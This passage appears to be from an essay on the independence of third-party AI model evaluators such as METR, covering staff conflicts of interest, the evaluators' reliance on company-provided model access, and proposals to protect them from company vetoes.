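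Finding qualified people may be harder than finding the money, because AI companies want to hire the same people who can interpret their training data. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to check that person's work. METR handled the conflict well, but a small evaluator will not always have a suitable colleague available.

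METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it still depends on the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and free use of them, and METR has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its access. Judging by its reviews of the February and August reports, this dependence does not seem to have made it timid so far. But a company with a veto could block a harsher review, and the public might never know it existed.

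It would help to give evaluators contracts for several years that guarantee their access whatever they conclude, and no company should be able to veto their findings. Someone other than the developer could also assign the evaluators, since a company that chooses its own can look for a friendly one. Anthropic's proposal that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and secure their funding would fit with this, as long as no single company can withdraw the money after a bad result. Publishing the evidence remains the best protection, because other researchers can then judge the evaluator's work themselves. Where a company's secrets prevent that, a second team could study the same data and write its own report, which would at least show whether two competent evaluators agree.
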